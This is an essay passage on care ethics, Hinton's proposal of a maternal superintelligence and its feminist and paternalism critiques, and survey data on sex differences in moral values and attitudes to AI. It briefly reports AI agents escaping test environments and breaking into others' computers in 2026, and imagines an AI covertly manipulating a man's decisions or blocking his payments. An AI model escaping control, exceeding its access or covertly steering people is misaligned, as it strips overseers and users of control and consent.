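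The political theorist Mary Dietz objected to taking the mother as the model in *Citizenship with a Feminist Face* (1985, later published in Spanish as *Ciudadanía con cara feminista*). Her main target was another theorist, Jean Bethke Elshtain, who hoped that mothers' attention to each vulnerable child could check cold, bureaucratic government. Dietz also criticized Ruddick for wanting to bring maternal thinking into public life.

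Dietz argued that a mother and child make a poor model for citizens because they are so unequal. The mother has nearly all the power, and the baby depends on her completely, while her need for the baby is only relative. Their bond is also exclusive, since a mother protects her own children rather than motherhood in general. But citizens try to treat one another as equals, and they share the work of governing with people they will never meet. Dietz thought Aristotle's idea of friendship or Hannah Arendt's idea of mutual respect came closer to the right bond. She added that love loses what makes it valuable when people try to extend it to a whole population.

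Dietz also asked what kind of government maternal values would lead to. An enlightened despot, a welfare state and a democratic republic can all keep children alive and treat the poor with compassion, so someone whose only standard is protecting vulnerable life has no reason to prefer the republic. This is a serious problem for Hinton, whose AI mother would be an enlightened despot. He can say she would keep humanity alive, but maternal values alone give her no reason to let people govern themselves.

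Dietz made the same point through Sophocles' *Antigone*. Creon, the ruler of Thebes, forbids anyone to bury Antigone's brother. Her sister Ismene begs her to stay at home and keep quiet, but Antigone defies Creon openly and dies for it. Elshtain had treated Antigone as a heroine of family loyalty. Dietz replied that both sisters loved their brother, and that Ismene tried harder to keep the household safe. Antigone saw that Creon's order threatened the whole city as well as insulting her family, and she acted politically. An AI mother who cared above all for people's safety would presumably advise them to stay at home and keep quiet, as Ismene did.

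Dietz accepts that motherhood can give women a reason to act politically. She mentions the women who campaigned against drunk driving, and those who fought for their families at Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State that developers had built next to a chemical dump. But she insists that these women then had to deal with other people as fellow citizens, not as a mother deals with her child.

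### One-sided care

The philosopher Sarah Hoagland was more concerned about the carer. In 1990 she objected that Noddings had based her ethics on a mother who gives a great deal and can expect little in return. She argued that a wife who followed this ideal would have no good reason to leave a husband who lived off her kindness. She also thought that people should depend on a parent or teacher only for a time, and that part of a carer's job is to end that dependence.

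Hinton cannot easily defend one-sided care from machines by saying that a machine feels nothing and so cannot be exploited. He told Zhao that he believes AI systems are already conscious, and that they deny it mainly because they have learned from people who have the wrong idea of consciousness. If he is right, developers who followed his advice would be creating conscious beings and training them to care less about themselves than about us. In Ira Levin's novel *The Stepford Wives*, husbands replace their wives with robots devoted to housework. What happens to the wives horrifies readers, but they might feel uneasy about the robots too if the robots could suffer.

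Hinton could reply that devotion is part of what makes a mother's life good, and that an AI system might also enjoy caring for people. That is possible, but a slave owner might say the same of a slave he had raised to enjoy serving him. The reply would be more convincing if the AI system could sometimes put its own interests first, as Gilligan thought a mature carer should.

### Why tying care to women may weaken both

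In *Beyond Gender Difference to a Theory of Care*, Tronto (1987) defended care as a subject for moral theory but thought feminists should stop presenting it as women's morality. She considered the evidence for a difference between the sexes inadequate. She also thought the claim was politically dangerous, even when meant as praise, because people who regard men as the norm will treat whatever is distinctive about women as inferior.

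Her best example is Kohlberg's response to Gilligan. He accepted that Gilligan had identified something real, but he divided morality into two kinds. The first, which his own scale measured, was impartial, universal and open to agreement among people in general. The second concerned special obligations to family and friends, and he illustrated it with a woman's account of her decision to divorce. This division confined care to private life.

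Tronto replied that public rules determine what private choices people have. In a society whose shared norms ruled out divorce, the woman would have had no dilemma. If women accepted only private morality as their domain, they would be responsible only for what Tronto calls "moral leftovers", the questions that public morality leaves open.

Tronto was equally critical of the argument that women's values would improve public life, because anyone who says "we can be useful to you" leaves privileged men to decide what is useful. Her example is Jane Addams, an American social reformer whom the public adored for her good works. When the United States entered the First World War, Addams kept arguing for peace, and people who had praised her called her a traitor. She won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1931 but never regained her earlier influence. Her admirers had welcomed her values only until those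 values conflicted with something they thought more important.

Hinton's proposal partly escapes this criticism, since he wants care to override all of a machine's other goals rather than be a private or secondary value. But company executives would still decide whether to build the machine, and could drop the idea if it cost too much. Women would also gain nothing from its success. The machine would acquire a mother's virtues and enormous power, while the women who look after children and the sick might be no better paid.

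Tronto also suggests that the concern for care Gilligan heard in women might be common to subordinate people of either sex. She cites the anthropologist John Langston Gwaltney, who recorded black Americans praising generosity, partly because anyone might need help some day, and describing white Americans as greedy and self-involved. The Chicano, Eskimo and Indian children who talked to Robert Coles made similar criticisms. Tronto calls this evidence circumstantial and says that, as far as she knew, nobody had tested minority groups with Gilligan's methods.

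The implications of Tronto's explanation for AI depend on how subordination might produce care. Servants learn to read their employer's mood because their job depends on it, while the employer can ignore theirs. If care is mainly the attentiveness of the weak, a superintelligence would not need to develop it. But Tronto also suggests that people learn to care by looking after others, work that falls mostly to white women and to people from minorities. On that view, privileged men who escape the work are "morally deprived", and a machine might learn to care if its makers gave it the right experience. Her explanation would then be a reason to train a system in caring rather than model it on women.

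### Ruddick's and Held's answers

Ruddick agreed with her critics more than they sometimes acknowledged. She thought feminism had to change maternal thinking before it entered politics, because otherwise mothers might train their children to obey whoever was in power. She also named humility as a virtue of mothers, by which she meant accepting that a child has a separate and partly uncontrollable life. A mother who gave up her own judgement to please her family would not be a good example of maternal thinking in Ruddick's sense.

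Ruddick's political claims were also narrower than the one Dietz attacked. *Mothers, Birthgivers, and Peacemakers* summarises her as arguing that maternal work gives mothers distinct motives for rejecting war, skill in resolving conflicts without violence and a critical view of military thinking. A mother whose two sons are fighting over a bicycle has to find a settlement that all three can live with. A diplomat could learn from that without treating other countries as children. But Ruddick's argument explains why someone would oppose a war better than it explains why everyone should have a vote, so it does not fully answer Dietz.

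Held answers that a mothering person uses power to try to make the child more powerful, unlike a general, who uses it to make others submit. She offered the relation between mothering person and child as a corrective to the contract model, not as the only pattern for society. If the mothering goes well, it produces the equal citizens that Dietz wants and ends the dependence that troubled Hoagland.

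Held's answer works because children grow up. But in Hinton's proposal the "babies" are already adults, and the machine looking after them will always be far more intelligent than they are.

### Li's case for human agency

Fei-Fei Li rejected Hinton's framing in the name of human dignity and agency, and thinks that people should refuse to be the babies. In 2025, she said it is people's responsibility "at every single level" to create and use technology responsibly, according to ABC17 News. Later that year, she told Zhao (2025) in *“I believe in humanity, not AI,” Fei-Fei Li Tells NextFin Founder* that AI is and will remain a tool, and that the steering wheel must always be in human hands. She called this the agency that humanity must never give up.

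Under Li's principle, people should "never" give up control, even if they would live longer and suffer less under an AI mother and most of them would vote to have one. She therefore thinks that people would lose something by the arrangement even if it went well.

Hinton disagrees with her mostly about the facts. He thinks people will not be able to control a machine that becomes far more intelligent than they are. The agents that escaped from their test environments in the summer of 2026 give his view some support, because an ordinary tool does not break into someone else's computers on its own. Egan reported that Li, on a panel with Hinton soon afterwards, criticised both "doomerism" and utopian talk, and said that every tool is a double-edged sword and will do harm if people do not use it properly.

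Li could also answer that people should not build a machine they cannot steer. Hinton would have trouble disagreeing, since he has called for a ban on superintelligence. He offers the AI mother as the best outcome if someone builds a superintelligence anyway. The concern for dignity is then a reason to avoid needing an AI mother, but it does not show what would be better once a superintelligence exists.

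Harrison Dupré doubts that people must choose between dominating AI and becoming its helpless babies. People have other options, such as not building the most powerful systems or limiting each system to a narrow job. But those options require companies and governments to hold back for as long as the technology exists, and Hinton does not expect them to.

### When does protection become paternalism?

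Paternalism means interfering with someone's choice, against his will, for his own good. Not all protection is paternalistic. In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge, with no time to warn him. Mill argued that a bystander may pull him back without really infringing his liberty, because the man does not want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, the bystander should warn him and let him decide.

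An AI system could apply the same test. Suppose a man is about to send his savings to a fraudster posing as his grandson. If the system delays the payment and tells him who the recipient is, it is helping him do what he wants, which is to help his grandson. Now suppose he wants to use his savings to open a café. The system tells him that four out of five cafés like his fail within three years, and he replies that he has dreamed of this since he was a boy. If the system then blocks the payment, it is treating him as a child.

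A superintelligence would make the test harder to apply. It would always know something relevant that the man did not, so it could always claim that his choice was uninformed. It might also never need to block a payment, because an AI mother as persuasive as Hinton expects could arrange for the man to meet a friend who would talk him out of the café, and he would believe that he had changed his own mind.

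One way to extend Mill's test is to ask whether the man would object if he knew what the system was doing and why. He would probably thank it for exposing the fraudster, but he would be furious about the friend. A good enough persuader could also talk him out of his anger, so the test would have to rely on what he thought before the system started influencing him.

Small protections can also combine to keep people very safe but leave them few important decisions. A system would save lives if it stopped people from riding motorcycles, climbing mountains, drinking or eating what they liked. Each of these rules, judged separately, might prevent more harm than it caused.

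### A child who never grows up

Hinton can argue that a good mother does not aim to protect her child forever. Ruddick made fostering growth one of a mother's tasks, so a machine that mothered well would want people to become independent. But Hinton's slide in Toronto referred to humans realising their "full but rather limited potential", and he takes it for granted that they will never catch up with their AI mother.

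Whether an AI mother would keep humans as children for ever depends on her standard for letting go. She might wait until her child's judgement is as good as her own, in which case humans would never qualify. Or she might wait only until the child can run its own life reasonably well, even if she remains much wiser. A twenty-year-old may marry whom he likes, for example, even if his mother has a Nobel Prize and would choose better. Most adults already meet this second standard, so an AI mother who used it would have to treat them as grown-up children from the start.

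The mother of grown-up children is a much better model than the mother of a baby. She may still help and advise them, but she lets them make their own mistakes. However, she does this partly because she has no choice. Her children have wages, friends and the protection of the law, and they can move to another city. People living with a superintelligence would have only the independence it allowed them, and it could take that away. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that someone in this position is not free even if the stronger party never interferes, as with a slave who has a kindly master.

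Some children never become independent, and their mothers do not love them less. The philosopher Eva Feder Kittay, who writes about dependency workers, has a daughter, Sesha, with severe intellectual disabilities. Kittay has described how a carer learned to go at Sesha's pace instead of her own. Hinton told Zhao that mothers want the best for their children whatever their abilities, and that a superintelligence should have the same attitude to people. Sesha's example supports his view, because it suggests that lifelong dependence need not be degrading and that a superior mind need not despise an inferior one. But a good carer also lets people do what they can for themselves. Most adults can manage their own affairs, so a machine that cared for them as well as Sesha's carers cared for her would let them do so.

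Li's remarks about upbringing suggest another difficulty. Speaking as a mother and a teacher, she told Zhao that children are naturally curious, and that parents protect this curiosity by sharing the child's joy in discovery. She said adults often fail to do this because they are thinking about usefulness. To protect curiosity in this way, an AI system that could answer every question might have to withhold some answers, much as a father lets his daughter finish a jigsaw puzzle that he could complete in a minute. The father can wait because nothing important depends on the puzzle. A biologist looking for a cure for cancer might also prefer to find it herself, but her patients would want her to have the answer immediately. If the system withheld the cure for the sake of her growth, people would die because of the delay, and the decision would also be paternalistic.

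A machine could respect people's private choices about work, religion and friends, yet give them no say in public decisions about war, energy supplies and the development of other AI systems. Good mothering offers little guidance here, because families do not choose who is in charge by voting. People who want to keep governing themselves will need the political values that Dietz thought maternal thinking could not supply.

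### Can anyone install selflessness?

Religious conservatives have a different reason for rejecting the AI mother. Maria Baer, who writes for the Christian magazine WORLD, agrees with Hinton that without selflessness all relationships become struggles for power. She credits him, an "avowed materialist", with stumbling on a sacred truth. But she denies that engineers can build selflessness into anything. She argues that selflessness makes no practical sense, so a person has to choose it again and again, with the help of the Holy Spirit. She believes humans are the only created beings who can do this, because God made them in his image.

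Baer bases part of her case on biology. She says that self-sacrifice works against survival, and that evolutionists explain it only by arguing in a circle, such as by saying that people came to admire selflessness because it is admirable. Hamilton's rule avoids this circularity because it explains parents' sacrifices without assuming that anyone admires them.

Baer's claim about choice does not depend on the biology. But a machine that could choose selflessness in her sense could also refuse it, and a single refusal might be enough to end humanity. An AI system that met Baer's standard would therefore not satisfy Hinton, because the freedom that makes a mother's sacrifice admirable would be dangerous in a superintelligence.

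Baer and the feminists both object to the idea of a maternal instinct, though they disagree about a great deal else. Ruddick wrote that every mother is in a sense adoptive, because even a woman who has given birth must commit herself to looking after the child. Boran denies that women sacrifice themselves by nature. Hinton explains a mother's devotion by her hormones and her baby's unbearable crying, which makes it sound easier to copy and gives her less credit for it.

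## Do women and men differ in their moral values and in their views of AI?

Many people who want AI to have feminine or maternal values assume that women care more about others than men do. In 1987, Tronto considered the evidence for this difference inadequate, but psychologists have since tested hundreds of thousands of people. On average, women score a little higher than men on most measures of care, and they are more reluctant to harm one person to save others. They are also more wary of AI. But the sexes overlap so much that knowing someone's sex does little to help predict their values.

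### Testing Gilligan's claim

Gilligan's book criticised Kohlberg's scale in 1982. Two years later, the psychologist Lawrence Walker reviewed results from 108 samples of people who had taken Kohlberg's tests and found very few major differences between the sexes. Under Kohlberg's latest scoring rules, the evidence did not show that men reached higher stages. The psychologist Diana Baumrind disputed Walker's conclusion.

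Walker's review could not settle whether women reason from care more often than men, because Kohlberg's tests mainly measure reasoning about justice. Other researchers therefore asked people about moral dilemmas and classified the considerations they raised. For example, a woman deciding whether to move her father into a nursing home raises a care consideration if she worries that he would be lonely there, and a justice consideration if she complains that her brother should do his share. In interviews with 50 college students, half of them women, both sexes used both kinds of reasoning, but the women were more likely to rely mainly on care. The choice of dilemma also strongly affected the answers, so part of any difference between the sexes may come from the dilemmas people consider.

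Jaffee and Hyde, in *Gender Differences in Moral Orientation* (2000), pooled the results of studies comparing women's and men's moral reasoning. Women scored higher on care reasoning (d = 0.28) and men on justice reasoning (d = 0.19). The effect size d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of scores within the groups. Psychologists usually call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The study features they examined explained only about a sixth of the variation in results, so it remains unclear why some studies found larger gaps than others.

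Women have a similar lead in moral sensitivity, the ability to notice that a situation raises a moral issue. *Gender Differences in Moral Sensitivity* (2011) combined 19 studies and found an average gap of 0.25 and no sign that it depended on participants' education.

Gaps of this size are typical of research on sex differences. In *The Gender Similarities Hypothesis*, Hyde reviewed 46 meta-analyses and concluded that men and women are similar on most psychological measures. According to W. W. Norton's *Methods Used to Study Sex/Gender Similarities and Differences*, 30% of the gaps she reviewed were negligible and another 48% were small.

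### Harming one to save many

Women and men differ more over dilemmas in which harming one person would save several. Suppose a woman is hiding from soldiers with her neighbours, and her baby starts to cry. The soldiers will find the group and kill everyone unless she smothers the baby. People who say she should do it may want to save the most lives, but they may also have unusually little objection to killing.

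To separate these motives, psychologists add a second version of each dilemma in which the harm does no good overall. The soldiers might want only to steal some food, for example. Anyone who weighs consequences will reject smothering the baby in that case, and so will anyone who refuses to kill on principle. The method, called process dissociation, assumes that a person decides by consequences with probability U. When he does not, he rejects the harm on principle with probability D. He therefore rejects harm that does no good with probability

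U + (1 − U) × D

and harm that saves lives with probability

(1 − U) × D

U is the first figure minus the second. Suppose Ruth rejects harm in 90% of the cases where it does no good and 60% of the cases where it saves lives. Her U is 0.30, and her D is 0.60 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.86. Tom rejects harm in 60% and 30% of the same cases, so his U is also 0.30, but his D is only 0.43. Tom approves of harm that saves lives more often than Ruth does because he minds harming people less, not because he gives consequences more weight.

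In *Gender differences in responses to moral dilemmas*, Friesdorf, Conway and Gawronski (2015) reanalysed 40 studies with 6,100 participants. They found that women were more inclined than men to reject harm on principle (d = 0.57), while men were only slightly more inclined than women to judge by consequences (d = 0.10). The researchers attribute the gap to emotional reactions to harm rather than to different assessments of the outcome.

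Some people who refuse to kill in moral dilemmas may simply prefer not to act. *Beyond Trolleyology* reviews experiments that measure this preference separately from sensitivity to moral norms and to consequences. In two American samples, women were more sensitive to norms than men and more inclined not to act. Women were also more sensitive to norms among Chinese students and Japanese online workers, but of these two groups, only the Chinese students showed a gender difference in the preference not to act, again with women more inclined not to. Women gave more weight to consequences than men in one American sample, and the other three samples showed no difference. These findings give little support to the idea that men consider consequences and women do not.

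These results do not match Gilligan's theory neatly either. Someone who refuses to kill regardless of the consequences is following a rule, which is closer to Kant than to an ethics of care. Amy looked for a way to save Heinz's wife without stealing. The dilemmas in these studies rule out such alternatives in advance, so the results cannot show whether women would look for one more often.

### What people say they value

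The largest studies use a questionnaire on "moral foundations", which are values such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. *Age, gender, and score distributions of moral foundations* (Zakharin and Bates, 2026) collects the results of earlier surveys, including two by Atari, Lai and Dehghani (2020). In this table, a positive d means women scored higher.

| Sample | People | Care (d) | Fairness or equality (d) |
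|---|---|---|---|
| Atari, Lai and Dehghani, 67 countries | 348,660 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Atari, Lai and Dehghani, second international sample | 11,969 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| New Zealand | 3,635 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Sweden | 2,282 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Mainly western countries | 2,478 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Revised questionnaire | 3,902 | 0.03 | 0.16 |

Although the sample covered 67 countries, about three-quarters of the people in it were American. Participants took the test on a website about morality, and people who seek out such a website may not be typical. The gap between women and men in care was much smaller in the second international sample, and it almost disappeared when researchers introduced a revised questionnaire.

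Zakharin and Bates gave the revised questionnaire to 830 Americans and 1,659 Britons, and this time women scored higher on care in both countries. The standardised effects were 0.17 and 0.16, which correspond to a d of about 0.3 if they are read as correlations. Women also valued equal outcomes more than men did, while men placed more value on loyalty, authority and proportionality, the idea that rewards should match what people contribute.

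Care was the highest-scoring value in both countries, averaging about 4 out of 5. So many people scored near the maximum that the questionnaire may understate differences among the people who value care most. Scores on some of the other values differed more by age than by sex. An 80-year-old could be expected to score 0.78 standard deviations higher than an 18-year-old on a combined measure of loyalty, authority, purity and proportionality. A developer worried that male staff will bias a system's values therefore has at least as much reason to worry about young staff.

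Most of this research comes from Western countries. Niazi, Inam and Akhtar (2020) surveyed 150 women and 150 men in Pakistan for *Accuracy of consensual stereotypes in moral foundations*, and the women there also scored higher on concern about harm.

All these surveys rely on what people say about themselves. A man who thinks tenderness is unmanly may rate himself low on care and still sit up all night with a sick child. The surveys also don't explain the gap. Biology could cause it, but so could the fact that women do more of the work of looking after others, as Ruddick's theory would suggest.

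### What a designer can infer from a small gap

Suppose that scores for care reasoning follow a bell curve in each sex, with an average of 50 points for men and 52.8 for women and a standard deviation of 10 for both. The gap is then 0.28 standard deviations (d = 0.28), the same as in Jaffee and Hyde's meta-analysis.

Let Φ(x) be the share of a bell curve that lies below a point x standard deviations above its average. The share of the two curves that overlaps is

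2 × Φ(−d ÷ 2) = 2 × Φ(−0.14) ≈ 0.89

or about 89%. This fits the figures that W. W. Norton gives, of 92% for a d of 0.2 and 80% for a d of 0.5.

Now pick one woman and one man at random. The difference between their scores varies more than either score alone, by a factor of √2, so the probability that the woman scores higher is

Φ(d ÷ √2) = Φ(0.198) ≈ 0.58

The woman will score higher about 58 times in 100. Someone guessing a person's sex from the score alone would be right about 56% of the time, hardly better than chance.

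A developer who hires one woman to rate a chatbot's answers therefore has little reason to expect her to score higher on care than a man would. If panels of ten women and ten men were compared, the women's average would be higher only about 73% of the time. Replacing all the men with women in a pool of thousands of raters would almost certainly raise the average, but only by 2.8 points.

He would do much better to measure care directly. If he gave the test to a large group of men and hired the top-scoring half, their average would be about 58, well above the average for all women. He would also need evidence that people who score well on the test give better ratings, because the size of the gap doesn't show that.

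Small differences matter more at the extremes. If the curves kept their shape that far out, about 4.3% of the women would score above 70, compared with 2.3% of the men, and women would make up nearly two-thirds of these very high scorers. A designer looking for such people would still have to test for them, because more than 95% of women would score lower.

### How women and men see AI

Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026) reports a survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026. Respondents said how they expected AI to affect them and society over the next twenty years.

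| View or habit | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| AI will affect me positively | 17% | 29% |
| AI will affect me negatively | 33% | 27% |
| AI will affect society positively | 11% | 22% |
| AI will affect society negatively | 43% | 36% |
| AI is advancing too quickly | 68% | 58% |
| AI is advancing at about the right pace | 14% | 23% |
| I use chatbots daily | 20% | 27% |

Women are twelve percentage points less likely than men to think AI will be good for them, but only six points more likely to think it will be bad for them. More women than men are unsure. Most men, like most women, think AI is advancing too quickly.

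*Women don't like AI. They have reasons* (Peck, 2026) reports that men still viewed AI more favorably than women in late September, when the bank Morgan Stanley polled 2,000 consumers. The percentage with a positive view minus the percentage with a negative view was +30 for men and −1 for women. The figure for women had fallen from +6 in April, while men's views had hardly changed.

A net score makes the difference between the sexes look bigger because it adds two gaps together. In the Pew survey, women's net score for AI's effect on society is 11 − 43 = −32 and men's is 22 − 36 = −14. The 18-point difference is the sum of an 11-point gap and a 7-point gap. In the Morgan Stanley poll, men and women differed less than people over and under 55 did, and as much as conservatives and liberals did.

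Men and women who disliked AI gave mostly similar reasons, such as scams and misinformation. Women were more likely to object to a data centre near their homes (44% versus 36%) and slightly more likely to say that AI was developing without enough safeguards (57% versus 54%). Men were more likely to worry about their data privacy (49% versus 39%).

Mothers and fathers may also experience AI differently. *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (Fox News, 2026) reports a January 2026 poll of 1,005 American voters. Fathers were among the most likely to say that AI had helped them (46%), and mothers were among the most likely to say it had harmed them (29%). Both groups were small, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

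Women and men differ mainly in how strongly they support AI regulation. Omni's *Undersökning* (2026) describes a Swedish survey of 1,082 people in February. More women than men wanted rules for AI, while men were keener on fewer rules for companies and a stronger industrial policy. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports that American voters across demographic groups broadly agreed in May that regulation was vital.

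Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that by September, 86% of American adults wanted AI companies to be required to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. If about half of the adults polled were men, at least about 72% of the men must have agreed, even if every woman did. A politician who wants stricter safety rules can therefore argue for them without appealing to women's values in particular.

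### Why are women warier?

Beatrice Magistro, Sophie Borwein and their colleagues tested whether attitudes to risk explain the gap between women's and men's views of AI. They surveyed 3,049 people in the United States and Canada in November 2023, according to *Women think artificial intelligence is riskier than men do, study finds* in The Brighter Side of News. NDTV reported that women averaged 4.87 and men 4.38, on a scale up to 10, when asked how far they agreed that the risks of generative AI outweigh its benefits. Women's average was about 11% higher, but only by about half a point.

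The researchers also asked people to choose between a guaranteed $1,000 and a 50% chance of $2,000, according to Northeastern Global News' *Faced with uncertainty, women are more skeptical of AI than men* (2026). The two options are worth the same on average, so choosing the guaranteed money shows a dislike of risk. Women were more averse to risk in general, and their jobs were more exposed to disruption by AI. Both factors helped explain why they rated AI as riskier.

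In an experiment within the survey, the researchers varied how likely it was that companies' use of AI would create more jobs than it destroyed. As this became less likely, women's support fell more steeply than men's. When the job gains were certain, the gap disappeared. At least on jobs, women and men seem to want much the same result but disagree about how much risk is acceptable. The experiment did not cover other worries, such as fraud or human extinction.

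Women may also be more reluctant to use a product they think harms other people. Stephany and Duszynski (2026), in *Women Worry, Men Adopt?*, looked for this reluctance in two British government surveys from 2023 and 2024, with 9,172 respondents. Overall, 20.9% of men and 15.5% of women used generative AI for personal purposes at least once a week. Among people who thought AI was a risk to mental health, the gap grew to 16.8 percentage points. It was 45.7 points among those who also said they understood AI well, which suggests that a lack of understanding doesn't fully explain the gap.

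Stephany and Duszynski then trained statistical models to predict who used AI often. In each age group, worries about mental health, the climate, privacy and jobs contributed more to the predictions for women than for men. They also compared similar people under 36 from the two surveys. When the person surveyed in 2024 was more optimistic about AI's effect on society, the share of women using AI rose from 14% to 34%. The rise for men, from 22% to 38%, was too uncertain to count as a clear difference. Better understanding of AI was associated with a clear increase in use among men but not among women.

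The results fit the idea that concern for society keeps women away from AI, but they do not prove it. Each year's survey sampled different people, and a woman who starts using a chatbot may become more optimistic because she finds it useful. The gender gap in personal use was also only 6 points among people who worried about both mental health and jobs, although if the idea were right, having both worries should widen the gap.

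Other researchers put more weight on familiarity. Fortune (2026) reported in March that a team from Stanford, Harvard and Berkeley found that women were less familiar with AI tools and less persistent in using them. *Gender differences in artificial intelligence* links women's greater anxiety about AI to stereotypes that discourage them from technical subjects and to a lack of role models and support. On this view, better training would reduce the gap.

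The Shorenstein Center's *Are Women Being Left Out of AI?* (2026) draws on a survey of more than 5,000 American adults, in which employed women were less likely than men to report training, mentoring or encouragement to use AI at work. Both men and women who had such support used and valued AI more. Women may also face a social penalty for using AI. Peck reports that the advocacy group LeanIn has found that colleagues often criticise women for using it and praise men.

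But women have been catching up with men in their use of AI without coming to like it. Pew Research Center found that the share of women who had ever used chatbots rose from 28% in 2024 to 47% in 2026, close to the 50% figure for men. In the survey for the Shorenstein Center, women were still more likely than men to say they had never used AI, but desktop browsing records showed no significant difference. Among those who used AI, men spent 4.6% of their browsing time on it and women 2.9%. Lack of experience with AI may explain some of women's doubts, but it does not easily explain why their opinion of AI fell between April and September.

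None of these surveys tested whether reasoning from care makes people warier of AI, which is the link that would matter most to supporters of feminine AI. Some evidence ties women's wariness to traits that have no obvious connection with care. In *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?*, women who considered ChatGPT a danger to humanity tended to be less extraverted and to score higher on right-wing authoritarianism, a measure of attachment to authority and convention.

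### From averages to values

Even if the gaps were much larger, with nearly every woman putting care first and nearly every man putting justice first, developers would still not know which value to build into AI. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that a statement about what is the case does not by itself imply what ought to be. To base a design on the survey, developers would need a further premise, such as that women are better judges of right and wrong, and they could not establish this by counting how many women agree with each other.

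Dismissing care as a female preoccupation, as some men might, is also a mistake. Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to reject an idea merely because of where it came from. Men's higher scores on proportionality are likewise no reason to think that workers should, or should not, be paid according to their contribution. If a new meta-analysis found no difference between women and men in care reasoning, the woman who wanted to stop taking her antidepressant would still need the same help.

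Women's greater caution cannot show that AI is too risky, either. The certain $1,000 and the gamble have the same average value, and neither choice is a mistake. A mother with no savings has good reason to take the certain money, whereas her rich neighbour can afford to gamble. Stephany and Duszynski rightly argue that men's lower concern about AI should not be the standard for judging women's, but women's higher concern is not automatically the standard either. Whether AI is developing too fast depends on what it is likely to do and on how much risk people may impose on one another.

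Treating an average as a group's opinion is also a problem. About one woman in seven told Pew that AI was advancing at the right pace. A government that slowed AI down in the name of women's values would be acting against these women's views while claiming to represent them, and most men would agree with the policy.

The best reply is that disagreement between the sexes is evidence that someone has overlooked something. If women doubt a product that its mostly male developers like, the women may have noticed a problem the developers never had to face. Standpoint theorists, who hold that people in a subordinate position can come to see things that those above them miss, would expect this to happen often. Suppose a company tests a scheduling system on its managers, who are delighted with it. The receptionists hate it because it changes their shifts at a day's notice and they cannot find childcare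 in time. The company learns something from their complaint that no amount of further testing on managers would have revealed.

This reply is persuasive up to a point. It gives developers a reason to find out why people disagree, which may be because they differ in experience, information or tolerance of risk. If the receptionists are right that the system disrupts childcare, the company should change it for that reason, which would be just as good if a male receptionist had pointed it out. If women reject a system because they wrongly believe that it records their conversations, the company should correct the mistake. And if Magistro's experiment is a good guide, a company could win over many sceptical women by guaranteeing their jobs, without deciding whose attitude to risk is correct.

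The reply also supports listening to men. In the Morgan Stanley poll, men who disliked AI were ten points more likely than women to cite data privacy, so an all-female team might also overlook a real problem. Differences by age, income and politics deserve the same attention, and some are as large as the difference between the sexes.

Gilligan's work shows that a disagreement can be useful even if the original account of it was wrong. Walker found little sign that women in general scored lower than men on Kohlberg's scale, but Amy's answer still pointed to something the scale had missed.

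## What would an ethics of care ask of AI and of those who govern it?

In 1987 Joan Tronto advised feminists to defend care without calling it women's morality. She followed her own advice in her later books, which treat care as work that any person or institution can do well or badly. Several proposals for AI use her account to apply an ethics of care without modeling care on motherhood.

### Tronto's phases of care

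Tronto and Berenice Fisher defined care in 1990 as everything people do to maintain, continue and repair their world so that they can live in it as well as possible. The definition covers a plumber fixing a boiler as well as a nurse dressing a wound. In *Moral Boundaries* (1993) Tronto divided care into four phases and matched each with a virtue, and in *Caring Democracy* (2013) she added a fifth. Suppose an old man who lives alone has stopped cooking:

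1. Caring about means noticing a need, and its virtue is attentiveness. A neighbour sees that the man has lost weight.
2. Taking care of means accepting the job of meeting the need, and its virtue is responsibility. The town council agrees to arrange his meals.
3. Care-giving means doing the work, and its virtue is competence. A cook prepares the food and a driver delivers it hot.
4. Care-receiving means finding out how the person responds, and its virtue is responsiveness. The driver learns that he throws the meals away because he can't open the containers.
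5. Caring with means sharing the work of care so fairly that everyone can rely on it, and its virtue is solidarity. The driver can expect someone to bring her meals when she is old.

Without the fourth phase, the council could truthfully report that it had delivered every meal on time even if the man went hungry. That phase also gives him a part in his own care, because he can explain what is wrong and suggest a different container, while the baby in Hinton's comparison can only cry.

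### Robots that lift patients

The philosopher Aimee van Wynsberghe brought these virtues into engineering in *Designing Robots for Care* (2013). She adapted value-sensitive design, a method in which designers identify the human values a product will affect before they build it. In her care-centred version, designers first describe where the robot will work, the task, the people involved and the type of robot. They then ask how people show attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness when they do the task, and what the robot would change.

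One of her examples is lifting a patient out of bed. A nurse who does this also feels him tense up, sees a new bruise and talks to him while he is frightened. A robot that lifts by itself avoids back injuries, but a machine that the nurse wears or operates can take the weight and still keep her in the room. A designer who had listed only the physical requirements would have no reason to prefer that machine to the robot.

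The method works best at showing what a hospital might lose by using a robot, but it doesn't settle whether the loss is worth accepting. A hospital with too few nurses may want the robot because it frees the nurse to leave, and some patients would rather have a machine than a stranger help them to the toilet.

### The 6-Pack of Care

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, and Caroline Green, director of research at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, apply Tronto's phases to public institutions. They introduced their framework in a podcast, *6-Pack of Care* (Tang and Green, 2025), as the subject of a book they were writing together. Five of its six principles, or "packs", correspond to Tronto's phases, and the sixth is their own.

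Their picture of a good future is nearly the opposite of Hinton's. In *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care*, a talk at Google DeepMind, Tang warned that people may become a garden that a much faster AI tends from above. Tang wants people to keep tending one another, with the help of many small AI systems. These are modeled on the kami, a spirit in Japan's Shinto tradition that belongs to one river or one tree and does not try to manage the rest of the forest.

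Tang also distinguishes vertical alignment, in which a system loyally serves whoever it works for, from horizontal alignment, in which many such systems help people to cooperate. A system can have the first without the second. For example, an AI that works for a company selling tax software might loyally lobby the government to keep tax forms difficult.

The project's website, Civic AI, gives each principle one main public measure:

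| Principle | Tronto's phase | Public measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attentiveness | Caring about | Which affected groups are missing from the record, or nearly so |
| Responsibility | Taking care of | The share of promises that have a named owner with proper authority, and that the owner keeps |
| Competence | Care-giving | The share of audited decisions that stay within the rules and leave a usable record |
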